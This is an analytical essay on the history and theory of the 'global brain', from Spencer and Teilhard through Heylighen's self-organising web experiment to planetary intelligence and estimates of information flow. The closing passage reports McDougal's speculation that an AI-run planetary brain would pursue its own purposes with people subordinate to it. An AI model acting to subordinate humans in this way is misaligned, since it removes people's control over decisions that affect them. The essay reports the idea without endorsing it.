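# Global brains and interplanetary superintelligence

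## What a planetary or galactic mind is supposed to be, and where the idea came from

A global brain is a planet-wide network of people and machines, regarded as one information-processing system that does for the planet some of what a brain does for a body. Proponents claim that enough connected intelligence becomes one larger intelligence. Most have the Earth in mind, but a few extend the claim to minds whose parts orbit a star or fill a galaxy. The idea is older than computer networks. By 1940, a Victorian philosopher, an ant specialist, a Jesuit, a playwright and several novelists had each worked out a version, though they did not all mean the same thing.

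At least three claims go under the one name, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. The network solves problems as a whole. It reaches answers that no member could have reached alone.
2. The network acts as one agent. It has goals, and it directs its parts toward them.
3. The network is one conscious subject. The whole has experiences, over and above those of its members.

A system can solve problems without having goals or experiences. A city's food market gets bread to millions of people by using knowledge that no single baker or shopkeeper has, but nobody supposes that the market wants anything. An army can carry out one plan for months, which makes it something like an agent, but the experiences belong to its individual soldiers. A mouse probably has experiences but solves rather few problems.

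Writers on the subject often conflate separate claims. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist who co-founded the Global Brain Group in 1996, is careful about agency in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000). He says the network makes decisions and solves problems but is not autonomous and could not stop obeying people. Like a market, it has only the goals that people bring to it. He is less careful about experience. He defines an emotion as a goal-seeking system's reaction to something that helps or hinders it, and concludes that the global brain will have emotions, citing the grief that followed the death of Princess Diana. But millions of separate people who had followed the same news felt that grief. This is good evidence that a network can synchronise people's feelings, but it gives no reason to think that anything larger than a person was grieving.

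### The basic terms

A live traffic map is a small working piece of a global brain in the sense above. Phones transmit their speed, software locates jams, drivers change their routes, and the map updates to reflect the changed traffic. A node is any person, computer or sensor that feeds information into a network or processes it there, so each phone is a node, and so is a driver who reports an accident.

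Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems together, whether or not the group is a mind. A pub quiz team has it if it scores higher than its best member would alone. A superorganism is a group of organisms that depend on one another so closely that they function like a single organism; a beehive is the usual example. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all kinds of thinking. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it only plays chess. A superintelligence would also need the same lead over humans in fields such as medicine, physics, law and persuasion. An interplanetary superintelligence is one whose working parts lie on more than one planet or around a star.

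Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part of a system to another, which causes the pauses in a television interview by satellite. Bandwidth is the amount of information a link can carry per second, though in the engineering formula for channel capacity it means the range of frequencies the link uses. With more bandwidth, a film that took all night to download might take a minute. High bandwidth doesn't guarantee low latency, though people often confuse the two. A van full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours. The difference matters for very large minds because engineers can add bandwidth by building more links, but the speed of light sets a minimum latency for any given distance.

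A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a hypothetical cloud of orbiting collectors that captures much of the energy output of a star or another cosmic power source. It would do the same job as rooftop solar panels, but with enough collectors to surround the Sun.

### Society as an organism

Comparisons between a state and a body go back to antiquity, and were usually made to defend the ruler. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer argued for the comparison in *Principles of Sociology*, which he began publishing in 1876. He wrote that societies and animals both grow, and that as they grow their parts become more distinct and take on different jobs. The parts then come to depend on each other, so that ironworkers must stop work if miners do, just as the heart soon stops if the lungs do. The whole also outlives its units, as a firm can carry on under its founder's name after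 all its original employees have died.

Spencer himself raised the objection that the citizens of a country, unlike the cells of an animal, do not touch. He answered that cooperation requires only that signals pass from part to part at the right time, and that language does between people what nerve impulses do inside a body. Nearly every later version of the global brain relies on some form of this answer, which applies equally if telegraph wires or optical fibre replace speech.

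Spencer considered society an organism but not a conscious subject. In the higher animals, he argued, feeling is concentrated in the nervous system, and the rest of the body exists to serve it. Citizens cannot specialise that far, since every one of them can still be happy or miserable. He concluded that there is "no social sensorium", no seat of feeling for the whole, and that society exists for its members rather than the reverse. His argument shows that feeling is not confined to a ruling part of society, but it does not rule out some further experience belonging to the whole. It also assumes that the units are people. A network in which most nodes were machines might have the division between feeling and unfeeling parts that Spencer thought a society could not have.

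The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in a 1910 lecture, *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds, reproduces and protects itself. The queen and the young winged males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and the sterile workers to the rest of its body. The colony resists merging with other colonies, and when conditions turn bad it moves together to a new nest. It can also repair some losses. If an experimenter removes all the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough body fat will raise another brood. If the experimenter removes the queen, a worker will often begin to lay eggs, but the repair is incomplete because these workers cannot produce new workers or queens.

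All of this happens without a ruler. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and Wheeler mocked the invisible guiding principle that the biologist Hans Driesch had proposed to explain such coordination. Ant colonies are thus fairly strong evidence that a group can act as a unit with nobody in charge, but it is less clear how far this applies to people. In *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, a history of these ideas, the writer Thomas Moynihan recounts that Wheeler himself emphasized that worker ants have lost their wings, their fertility and the organs they would need to live independently. People have their own children and plans, so they have reasons to defect that a sterile worker lacks.

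The word "superorganism" also comes from Wheeler, who first used it, according to Moynihan, in a comic speech in 1919 in which he pretended to read letters from a termite king. He knew that others had taken the idea much further. The German philosopher Gustav Fechner had called the Earth an organism, the planetary systems colonies, and the universe a single organism containing them all. Wheeler set the cosmos aside because, he said, it involved "too many ultrabiological assumptions".

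### The noosphere

The American geologist James Dwight Dana, who had spent years classifying crabs, came to believe that evolution everywhere tends toward bigger heads. In 1864 he announced that the Earth had entered an "Era of Mind". Darwin thought the theory was madness, but it caught on, and people began to look for signs that the planet was growing a brain. In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp compared a cross-section of a telegraph cable with one of a nerve.

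In the 1920s the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin developed the idea of the noosphere (from the Greek word for mind), a layer of thought around the Earth. They discussed it with each other but meant rather different things by it. Vernadsky's claim was about matter. Living things had already remade much of the planet's surface, and human thought was now doing so again by producing artificial compounds and new species. Billions of people could have that effect without agreeing with one another, so Vernadsky's evidence supports none of the three claims about a single mind.

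Teilhard did mean a single mind. He held that complexity and consciousness rise together through evolution, and that the Earth would come to form "a single vast grain of thought" as the links between people multiplied. This is the third claim in its purest form. Teilhard supported it with a supposed law of evolution, but did not explain how separate experiences would join.

Both men thought the outcome was inevitable. Vernadsky had worried in the 1920s that atomic energy might lead to self-destruction, but in 1943, during the Second World War, he wrote that the noosphere was too deeply rooted for the accidents of history to disturb. He based this on the long, unbroken ascent from amoeba to human being. This is weak evidence, because any species that can study its own history will find a past that led up to it.

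### A brain in the Sahara, a library and a galaxy

In April 1930 a London audience saw *Brain: A Play of the Whole Earth*, by Lionel Britton, a self-educated writer. In the play the human race builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara. It outgrows the desert, takes over the world's thinking and runs everything people do, until they function like its neurons. SF Encyclopedia's *Britton, Lionel* describes the tenets by which it governs as "ambiguously Utopian". The brain lasts until a wandering star strikes the planet, and in its last moments it mourns what people might have achieved had they collectivised sooner. Britton, a socialist with Stalinist sympathies, sided with the brain. He supposed that in billions of years worlds would link up too and give the universe a soul.

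This is the second claim, one agent with everyone else as its parts. The philosopher Bertrand Russell admired Britton but saw a problem with wanting such a mind, because brains govern bodies as autocrats. He asked whether anyone had reason to suppose "that hair and nails like being cut." Russell accepted that a world brain might work, but objected to how its parts would fare. The French novelist Gaston de Pawlowski had imagined something bleaker in 1912, an organism that forms unnoticed out of trade and machinery, subordinates humanity to its own upkeep, and has no experience. It is an agent but not a subject, a combination that is disastrous in Pawlowski's version but could also be harmless.

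H. G. Wells used the same word for something more modest. In *World Brain*, Wells (1937) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, made up of an index to all human knowledge, which a large staff would keep up to date, and the documents themselves on microfilm. Copies would be kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa so that no single disaster could destroy it. The Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet had described a similar scheme two years earlier, with a screen in every home. Wells called his version an "all-human cerebrum", and The Marginalian (2022) quotes him telling an audience that it would amount to "a memory and a perception of current reality" for the human race. He left decisions to people, and expected their conflicts to fade once they shared the same facts. The web now provides most of the encyclopaedia he wanted, but little of the peace he expected has followed.

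Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker*, also from 1937, took the idea to its largest scale. One species builds a globe of water in which sea creatures, connected by their nerves, form the single mind of a world. Rings of artificial worlds surround the stars, traps capture starlight for energy, and whole systems of worlds eventually merge into a galactic mind. The Centauri Dreams essay *Star Maker* (2011) traces Dyson spheres and the cosmic mind, among other ideas, to Stapledon's books.

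In Stapledon's novel, telepathy unaffected by distance holds the galactic mind together, so he never had to deal with latency, the first problem any real version would meet. He did see that such a mind would need continued effort to stay unified. In the novel, the galactic mind stops working when the stars begin to explode and each system has to defend itself.

### Later names, and four strands

More names for the idea appeared after the Second World War. In 1946 the philosopher Oliver Reiser described a world sensorium in which radio and radar served as nerves. The computer scientist Valentin Turchin expected people to join their nervous systems directly and form a "super-being". In 1977 he introduced the term metasystem transition for the step at which separate units come under a new level of control, as when single cells became animals. Peter Russell, a British physicist, published *The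 Global Brain* in 1982. The biologist Gregory Stock called the superorganism of people and machines Metaman, and the futurologist Joël de Rosnay called it the cybion, or cybiont.

These are roughly names for one thing, but their authors came to it by different routes, which Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, sorts into four strands:

- Organicism treats society as a living body. Spencer, Wheeler's human imitators and Stock belong here. Its weakness is that it plays down conflict, which has made it handy for rulers; a Roman consul is supposed to have quieted the plebeians by telling them that hands should not rebel against the other organs.
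- Encyclopedism aims at a universal store of knowledge, from Diderot through Otlet and Wells to Wikipedia. Its followers underestimate how hard it is to fit the world's knowledge into one scheme.
- Emergentism expects a higher consciousness to appear once there are enough connections. This is the strand of Teilhard and Peter Russell.
- Evolutionary cybernetics, which began with Turchin, asks how selfish units could come to work as one system, and what controls that would take.

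Heylighen criticises emergentism most strongly, and with reason. Peter Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress had argued that a new level of organisation appears at around ten billion units, because the brain was thought to have about ten billion neurons and the Earth would soon have about as many people. Later estimates put the number of neurons nearer 100 billion, so the two figures no longer matched. Even a perfect match would not have explained how or why the new level should arise.

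The fourth and last strand is Heylighen's own, a model of the web as a network that learns from its users. On agency, he rightly asks whether humanity is a superorganism, and he concludes that it is not one yet. His reason is that evolution has only rarely combined separate units into new wholes, because free riders, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, tend to undo them. This is a notable concession from one of the idea's main advocates, and it leaves the first claim, collective problem-solving, as the one with solid support.

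### From people to AI systems, and from the planet to space

As late as 2000, the global brain was a rival to artificial intelligence. Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ said that AI researchers wanted a machine that was intelligent on its own, while global-brain researchers wanted to make people collectively more intelligent. It also reassured readers that the global brain would cease to exist if people decided to stop using the network. That is true as long as people do the thinking, but it no longer follows once AI systems occupy many of the network's nodes, because they could keep exchanging messages after everyone had logged off. Moynihan thinks the spread of machine learning has reopened the question of whether individual humans will continue to drive history, and the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people are already becoming parts of an AI global brain.

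Replacing people with computers also makes the idea better suited to space, because computers don't need air, water or food. They mainly need power and a way to get rid of heat, and the Sun is the largest source of power within reach. This is the reasoning behind the Dyson Mind, a hypothetical intelligence that runs on a Dyson swarm. It is the closest thing in current speculation to Stapledon's minded star systems, except that its parts could not communicate faster than light.

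## The internet as a nervous system for society

Most early writers on the global brain described a planetary mind without explaining how it would work. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) tried to explain this. He took a definition of life from biology, a list of bodily functions from systems theory and a theory of control from psychology, and applied them to world society. He argued that the internet was becoming that society's brain. Unlike Spencer and Teilhard, he had also run an experiment, in which he and his doctoral student Johan Bollen built a tiny web that learned from its readers.

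### A society that makes its own parts

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules that carry out the reactions. Heylighen sees the same circle in society, where people use houses, schools and hospitals to bring up more people, who then build more of them. Societies rarely have offspring, but the definition doesn't require reproduction, and people without children are still alive.

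The definition requires closure, meaning that every component must come from other components of the same system. A country fails this test because it imports machines, workers and ideas, and firms and families fail it too. Heylighen concludes that only world society as a whole is alive in this sense. But he admits that the world economy runs on coal and oil, which ancient plants made, and so he allows self-production to come in degrees. This weakens his conclusion, because if Japan is somewhat alive and the whole world somewhat more so, there is no longer a clear reason to place the organism at the scale of the planet.

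Maturana and Varela, who would reserve the term for biological organisms, also required a living system to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Heylighen relaxes this condition. He says that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust already protect society, and that a hermit crab is alive even though it borrows its shell. But the crab grows its own skin inside the shell. The nearest equivalent to that skin in Heylighen's account is an immune system of police, courts and armies, which act against criminals and invaders much as white blood cells act against tumours and microbes.

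### Organs and functions

In 1978 the systems theorist James Grier Miller published a list of the jobs that any living system has to do, from a cell up to a society. Heylighen adapted it and matched each job to institutions:

| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestor | mouth and nose | mines, farms, oil wells |
| Converter | digestive system, lungs | refineries, processing plants |
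| Distributor | heart and blood vessels | roads, railways, pipelines |
| Producer | stem cells, glands | factories, builders |
| Storage | fat | warehouses, silos |
| Extruder | bladder, bowel, lungs | sewers, dumps, chimneys |
| Sensor | eyes and ears | reporters, researchers, satellites |
| Decoder | perception | experts, politicians, public opinion |
| Channel and net | nerves | telephone, post, mass media |
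| Associator | learning at synapses | scientific discovery |
| Memory | neural memory | libraries, databases |
| Decider | higher brain functions | governments, markets, voters |
| Effector | nerves that drive muscles | managers, ministers, automated machinery |

The match is perhaps too easy to make, since any group of people that eats, builds and keeps records will have something to put in most rows. Miller also applied his scheme to communities and single organs, which Heylighen does not count as organisms, so the list can't show that society is an organism. It is more useful as a checklist. In 2007 the internet already handled memory and communication well, and it had the beginnings of sensors and effectors in webcams and remotely controlled robot arms. People still did most of the associating and deciding, the functions Heylighen wanted to automate.

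### A controller with nobody in control

The American control theorist William Powers explained behaviour as a loop in which an organism compares what it perceives with a preferred state, acts to shrink the difference, perceives the result and acts again. A person who gets too cold shivers, warms up and stops shivering. The loop works only if small deviations set off fairly large corrections. Otherwise, body temperature would depend as much on the weather as on the temperature the body prefers.

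The loop does not need a separate controller. Heylighen's main example is the market, where the preferred state is a supply that meets demand, the price reflects any deviation from it, and production is the corrective action. If frost destroys part of the coffee harvest, the price rises and growers elsewhere produce more, even if they don't know about the frost. Supply then recovers and the price falls again.

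This account explains well how a system can regulate itself without a ruler, but it leaves out two things. Demand reflects only what people can pay for, so a hungry person without money has no effect on the price of bread. Heylighen also describes producers as responding at once, but a new coffee tree takes several years to bear fruit. By then the shortage may be over, so the slow correction can cause a new disturbance, a glut of coffee.

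Heylighen expected better communication to help because it lowers what he calls friction, the loss and delay of goods and messages in transit. Lower friction strengthens correction, but it also strengthens processes that feed on themselves, such as a stock-market panic in which selling sets off more selling. He recognized both effects and expected correction to outweigh self-reinforcement in the long term. In March 2007, the year before the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, he suggested that correction might already explain the low inflation and "surprisingly stable growth" of the networked economy.

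### Traces in a shared medium

Prices coordinate people who are trading, but much of what people do online involves no trade. To explain how this activity is coordinated, Heylighen uses stigmergy, which is coordination through traces that individuals leave in a shared environment. Biologists first described it in termites. Similarly, an animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, which makes the same route easier for the next animal, and enough crossings create a path that no animal set out to build. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* adds that the influence gradually reverses, as the network of paths the animals have made begins to direct their movements.

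He distinguishes traces that rank existing options from traces that create new ones. Ants rank routes by leaving scent on the way back from food, so a successful trail gets stronger and attracts more ants. Wasps create something new by adding cells to a half-built nest, where what one wasp has built affects what the next one adds.

Wikipedia is Heylighen's main human example of the creative kind. One person writes a paragraph, a stranger corrects a date, and a third person who knows the subject better rewrites it. The site saves every earlier version, so anyone can restore a deleted passage. When two editors keep reversing each other, a third may find wording that both will accept. By his account, a few dozen people had worked on a typical article, most of whom had never met or exchanged a message, and good passages survived because readers had no reason to change them.

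Heylighen's claim that this happens without hierarchy, plan or direct communication is too strong, because Wikipedia has discussion pages, written policies, and administrators who can lock an article or block a user. The traces probably coordinate most of the editing on an article about a beetle, but editors of an article about a disputed border need to argue, and sometimes they need a referee. Still, Wikipedia is solid evidence for collective intelligence, since no single contributor could have written it. Heylighen also likens this kind of work to conscious thought, but the comparison is about how ideas get combined and is not evidence that the network feels anything.

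### How a web could learn

In the brain, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession, a principle named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, transferred it to web pages. Every link has a strength, and each page lists its links with the strongest at the top. When a reader goes from page A to page B and then to page C, three rules apply:

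- Frequency: each link the reader followed (A to B, and B to C) gains 1.
- Transitivity: the shortcut from A to C gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: the reverse links (B to A, and C to B) gain 0.3 each.

Take three pages called "mind", "idea" and "theory", with small random starting strengths. The first reader goes from "mind" to "idea" to "theory". A second reader goes straight from "mind" to "theory".

| Link | Start | After first reader | After second reader |
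|---|---|---|---|
| mind to table | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| mind to idea | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| mind to theory | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| idea to theory | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| idea to mind | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| theory to idea | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| theory to mind | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

After one reader, the shortcut rule has moved "theory" above "table" on the page for "mind", although nobody has yet chosen "theory" there. The second reader chooses it, which moves it to the top. Had the second reader ignored it, later choices would soon have pushed it down the list. Under these rules, link strengths never fall, so a link drops only when others overtake it.

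Bollen and Heylighen tested the scheme in 1995 on a web of the 150 most frequent English nouns, in two runs of a few weeks, according to Principia Cybernetica Web. Each page showed one noun and its ten strongest links, and readers could ask for ten more. The links started with random strengths. Volunteers from newsgroups and mailing lists started at a random noun, chose the listed word they most strongly associated with it, and repeated this from that word's page, typically for about ten steps. Around 600 people took part in each run, and only the second run used the symmetry rule.

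The web organised itself quickly. At the start, the list for "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the whole web it began with "thought" and "idea", and by 4,200 "knowledge" had settled in third place. Most nouns had joined groups of related words after only 2,500 choices, although there were about 22,500 possible links. The finished web contained nine clusters, and the experimenters gave them names such as "time" ("century", "evening", "week") and "control" ("authority", "power", "influence"). Not every word fitted its cluster; "side", for example, ended up in the one for thinking.

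Readers tend to pick whatever is at the top of a list, so links that gained an early lead by chance might have kept it. The best evidence against this is that the two runs, with different volunteers and different random starts, produced similar webs, whose clusters overlapped by 76 per cent. Bollen and Heylighen's *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, a fuller account of the experiment, reports a moderate correlation of 0.58 between the two sets of links, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The experimenters said that two runs were too few to settle the matter. Popularity did distort the first run. Nearly every path led into one dense group of words, and pages outside it got too few visitors for their links to develop much. The symmetry rule reduced this problem by adding links back out of the group.

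The web mostly recorded associations the volunteers already knew, such as the one between "mind" and "thought", but its rules also contributed a small part of the intelligence. At least six of the twenty strongest links in the second run got their first boost from a shortcut or a reverse link, before any reader had chosen them. The rules generated these connections and readers then tested them.

Bollen and Heylighen never measured the volunteers' mental associations, so they also trained 20 webs with a simulated reader whose associations they knew. The resulting webs correlated with those associations at 0.82. However, the researchers had taken the associations from the earlier webs, and the simulated reader followed them consistently, so this was an easier test than a crowd of people would be. The result shows that the rules can recover a pattern already present in readers' choices.

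The finished web could also answer simple questions by spreading activation, in which a program starts from several words at once and follows their strongest links to find where they meet. From "society" and "control" it reached "government". In *Towards a Global Brain*, Heylighen (1997) thought that the web, within its 150 words, played a French television word-guessing game about as well as a person.

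Extending the rules to the real web would have meant changing how web servers communicate, so that the server holding page A could detect that a reader had gone on to C. Real pages also need some check on quality, because a page with a promising title may be poor. Bollen and Heylighen suggested withholding the bonus from a page that a reader leaves at once. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* said that nobody had yet applied the scheme to the whole web, but cited a related method, Google's PageRank, which uses the choices of people who write links rather than those of people who follow them. PageRank scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it, repeating the calculation until the scores settle.

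### An infant brain

A web that learns associations can still overwhelm its readers with useless information. In *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain* (2003), Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues compared the internet to an infant's brain, which cannot easily tell useful information from noise. They noted that a search for "complex systems" might turn up an office complex. As a brain matures, it prunes connections that only distract.

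They held that information in a global brain has to arrive fast enough, carry meaning that the recipient can use, and be open to everyone who could contribute. The internet had largely solved the problem of speed, though some journals still took over a year to review an article. It had done less about access, since costly journal subscriptions shut out researchers in poorer countries.

How fast communication needs to be depends on the process. A nerve impulse lasts a few milliseconds, a listener's attention minutes or hours, and a fashionable research topic months or years. A delay of several seconds spoils a conference call, but recordings of scientific conferences drew most of their audience in the week after the event, so Gershenson and colleagues considered a delay of about a week almost real time for a conference.

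They also defended the threshold of ten billion units against later, higher counts of neurons. They thought a factor of ten matters little in complex systems, and that faster links could make up for fewer nodes. But this makes the threshold nearly useless, because if it can shift tenfold and also be adjusted for speed, almost any network could be said to fit it.

Their remedy for noise was the Semantic Web, a project to attach machine-readable labels to documents so that software could recognise "31", for example, as somebody's age. They predicted that labelling was unlikely to catch on widely if it took authors extra time, and this has held up well. Most authors never added labels, and search engines and language models now work with unlabelled text instead.

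### Metaphor, conflict and freedom

Heylighen answers the objection that "brain" is only a metaphor by arguing that societies and animals are both self-producing systems, and that the useful question is whether treating society as an organism explains more than treating it as a crowd. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, presented the learning web as the step "from metaphor to model". That description fits the learning rule, which is specific enough to program and test, but it fits the superorganism less well. Heylighen does not think humanity is a full superorganism yet, and likens it to a sponge, whose cells can also survive apart. He grants that a weaker theory of social evolution could probably explain most of the trends he describes. CLEA's *global brain and the future information society*, the web page of his research centre in Brussels, still calls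 the global brain a "guiding metaphor".

Others object that humanity has no common goal and no controller. The market example answers the objection about a controller, but the one about goals is harder to answer. Heylighen argues that people everywhere value health, safety, friendship and freedom, and that countries which cut themselves off fall behind and eventually rejoin. But people who agree that health is good still disagree about who should pay for hospitals. He accepts that markets ignore pollution and need a government to correct them, which means that different parts of the system have conflicting aims. A thermostat also has a goal of a sort, but many thermostats with different settings, some in the same room, do not add up to one agent.

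The political objection is that a superorganism makes people into cells and leads to dictatorship. Heylighen answers with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it faces. A society in which everyone thought alike could therefore handle very few disturbances. Even an ant colony would starve if no ant ever left the established trails. He adds that the Soviet planners failed because they had no working feedback, and that rules can increase freedom. For example, a rule about which side of the road to drive on lets everyone travel safely.

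These are good arguments against a badly run superorganism. But they justify freedom on the grounds that variety is useful, so they don't protect a person whose freedom is of no use to the whole. Heylighen also calls global integration "inescapable", an odd word in a defence of freedom. He allows for hermits, but expects few people to resist the benefits of belonging.

Some of the practical reassurances look weaker now. Principia Cybernetica Web said that a learning web would only ever add links, so minority views would lose nothing. But in the noun experiment, only about one reader in four asked to see past the first ten words on a list, so most readers might never see a link in eleventh place. The same page promised that personal profiles would stay on each user's own computer, though it acknowledged that many firms were already collecting customer data. It said that one central database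 of everyone's browsing fit the idea poorly and would probably be temporary, but large companies went on to build businesses around such databases.

A network that spreads knowledge also spreads falsehood and panic. This problem could not arise in the noun experiment, because the question of which word goes best with "mind" has no false answer. On the real web, a popular page can be wrong, and every visit strengthens the links to it. Heylighen said that learning links would help even the smallest groups find like-minded people, and his examples included the Heaven's Gate cult. Gershenson and colleagues likened spam and terrorist networks to migraine and epilepsy, patterns of collective firing that harm the brain.

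Heylighen expects defences to evolve. When animals developed a bloodstream, microbes could travel through the body more easily, and white blood cells evolved to deal with them. But animals have good immune systems because countless animals with bad ones died, and there is only one world society. Heylighen answers that selection works on the parts of the network, which have to keep adapting to one another. However, selection among the parts favours whatever benefits each part, and spam benefits the spammer. Defences may well come, as spam filters did, but people will have to design and pay for them.

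### What would count against the model

Heylighen said that one failed prediction would be a reason to think harder about the model, and that several would be reason enough to look for a better one. He expected most of his predictions to come true within 10 to 20 years of 2007, or by 2027 at the latest. They included an automated delivery network (perhaps running through tunnels into people's basements), an immune system for computers, a web that learns new associations by itself, a global consensus on values, and less power for governments and corporations.

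The learning web now exists in recommendation systems and search rankings that adjust to what people click. Security software does part of an immune system's job. But most parcels still come by van, there is no sign of a consensus on values, and a few corporations own most of the learning systems. By Heylighen's own standard, these failures count somewhat against the superorganism model, though he never specified how many failures he meant by "several". The narrower idea that simple rules acting on the traces people leave can organise what they know has held up much better.

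A stricter test would examine the theory's central claim, that better connections strengthen correction more than they strengthen runaway processes. That claim would be wrong if, over decades of improving communication, shortages, market panics and false rumours lasted longer and did more damage. Heylighen gives correction the advantage only "in the longer term", so he would first have to specify how long that is.

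## The Earth as a whole as the unit of intelligence

Heylighen's superorganism consists of people and their machines. In 2022 the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker proposed the whole planet, including its bacteria, forests, oceans and air, as a larger candidate for intelligence. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that a planet's inhabitants acquire and apply on a global scale, so that it becomes part of how the planet works.

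Frank, Grinspoon and Walker's best example so far of planetary intelligence is the repair of the ozone layer. Scientists found that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, and governments agreed to phase them out. Knowledge about the whole planet changed what people did to it. They call this only a beginning, because separate governments and individuals still made the decisions.

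A global brain succeeds if it solves problems well, but planetary intelligence succeeds only if life and technology together keep the planet habitable. A civilisation with an excellent global brain would lack planetary intelligence if it ruined its own climate. Planetary intelligence also needs no central thinker. The three even suggest that a benevolent dictator who managed the planet well would not count, because the control would be local. By contrast, *A predictive scaling framework for hierarchical living systems* (2026) describes an "Anthropogenic Earth" that extends out to the artificial satellites and has humans as its regulatory centre. But people have so far changed the climate without regulating it.

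### Five properties and four stages

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker list five properties that an intelligent planet should have:

- Emergence: the whole behaves in ways that nobody could predict from the parts alone, and it shapes what the parts do.
- Networks: flows of matter, energy and information connect living things with air, water and rock.
- Semantic information: some of the information means something to whatever receives it. Sugar in a pond may be more concentrated at one end whether or not anything lives there, but the difference means food only to a bacterium that can swim toward it.
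- Complex adaptation: many partly independent agents adjust to one another and produce patterns that then influence the agents.
- Autopoiesis: the system keeps producing the conditions it needs to exist. This is the same idea that Heylighen applied to world society.

A planet acquires these properties in stages. Its biosphere is the collective activity of all its life, and its technosphere is the collective activity of all its technology.

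| Stage | On Earth | Relation to the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | until about 2.5 billion years ago | life has only weak effects on air, sea and rock |
| Mature biosphere | from then on | life alters the whole planet, and feedbacks may help to stabilise it |
| Immature technosphere | today | technology alters the whole planet by accident |
| Mature technosphere | not yet | civilisation deliberately keeps its effects within safe limits |

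The second stage began around the time that microbes filled the air with oxygen. The Earth is now in the third. It has global networks full of meaningful information, but it lacks autopoiesis, because industry is damaging the conditions it depends on. If a population grows faster than the climate's natural processes can respond, it pushes the planet into a new state. In one simple model that Frank built with other colleagues, this happened around the year 2800, and the population then halved within three centuries.

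Oddly, this scheme rates today's Earth as less intelligent than the Earth before people. "Intelligence" here means something close to sustainability. That weakens the trio's conjecture that long-lived civilisations will turn out to have planetary intelligence, since a civilisation must sustain itself to be long-lived.

In *Planetary Intelligence*, Walker gives a better reason to apply the word "intelligence" to the whole Earth. No single ant can visit every possible nest site, but a colony can choose well by combining reports from many ants that have each seen a few. Similarly, climate change is too large and slow for any one person to experience, and governments and companies are too small and short-lived to manage it. Walker wants systems that monitor the planet and its technology over decades or centuries. She calls this goal "artificial global intelligence" and prefers it to the usual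 aim of building a machine with general intelligence.

### Counting the bits

If a planet can be intelligent, it would be useful to measure how much information moves around it. In *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023) roughly estimated this by multiplying four numbers: how many communicators there are, how many partners each has, what share of them are communicating at any moment, and how fast information passes between a pair.

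| Factor | Microbes | People talking |
|---|---|---|
| Communicators | 7 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Partners for each | 6 | 10 |
| Share communicating | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Bits per second per pair | 0.0001 | 39 |
| Total bits per second | about 1.7 × 10²⁴ | about 3 × 10¹¹ |

The microbes are bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus, which outnumber all other cells by about a thousand to one. The estimate includes only microbes in biofilms, the slimy colonies where roughly half of them live, and assumes that each signals only to its immediate neighbours. The share of 0.004 is based on the assumption that 40 per cent of cells are active and that these communicate 1 per cent of the time. The rate per pair comes from an experiment with gut bacteria engineered to transmit data. Rates in other experiments were a hundred times higher.

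Lingam and colleagues used internet traffic as their measure for technology. In 2017 it came to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second, more than a thousand times the figure for all human conversation. They assumed that traffic grows by 26 per cent a year, doubling every three years. That put technology at about 10¹⁵ bits per second in 2022, roughly a billionth of the biosphere's figure. If that growth continued, technology would overtake the biosphere around 2113.

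The date when technology catches up depends much more on future internet growth than on how fast microbes communicate. If microbes communicate a hundred times faster than Lingam and colleagues assumed, the date is only about twenty years later. But if internet growth halves to 13 per cent a year, the date moves to about 2200. Lingam and colleagues warn that exponential growth may not last that long. The physical capacity of the links is one obstacle.

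None of these figures measures thought. A film in high definition takes several times as many bits as the same film in standard definition, but the plot is the same. The estimate also leaves out whatever happens inside each communicator, so a mathematician who worked silently for a year would add nothing to it. The microbes' total is a sum of very local exchanges. A bacterium in a Norwegian fjord gets no information from one in the Pacific, whereas an email can cross the world in under a second. Lingam and colleagues suggest that later work should measure semantic information, which would be closer to what Frank, Grinspoon and Walker require, but nobody yet knows how to measure it for a planet.

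### Giving the planet a brain

In *Could a planet really develop a brain?*, an excerpt from his 2025 book *Gaia Wakes*, the economist Topher McDougal argues that the Earth may grow a literal central brain of chips, cables and data stores, run by AI. He expects it to develop out of corporations, governments and international bodies as AI links them more closely. Its decisions would usually be compromises among its parts. People would have supporting roles, subordinate to a higher intelligence with its own purposes.

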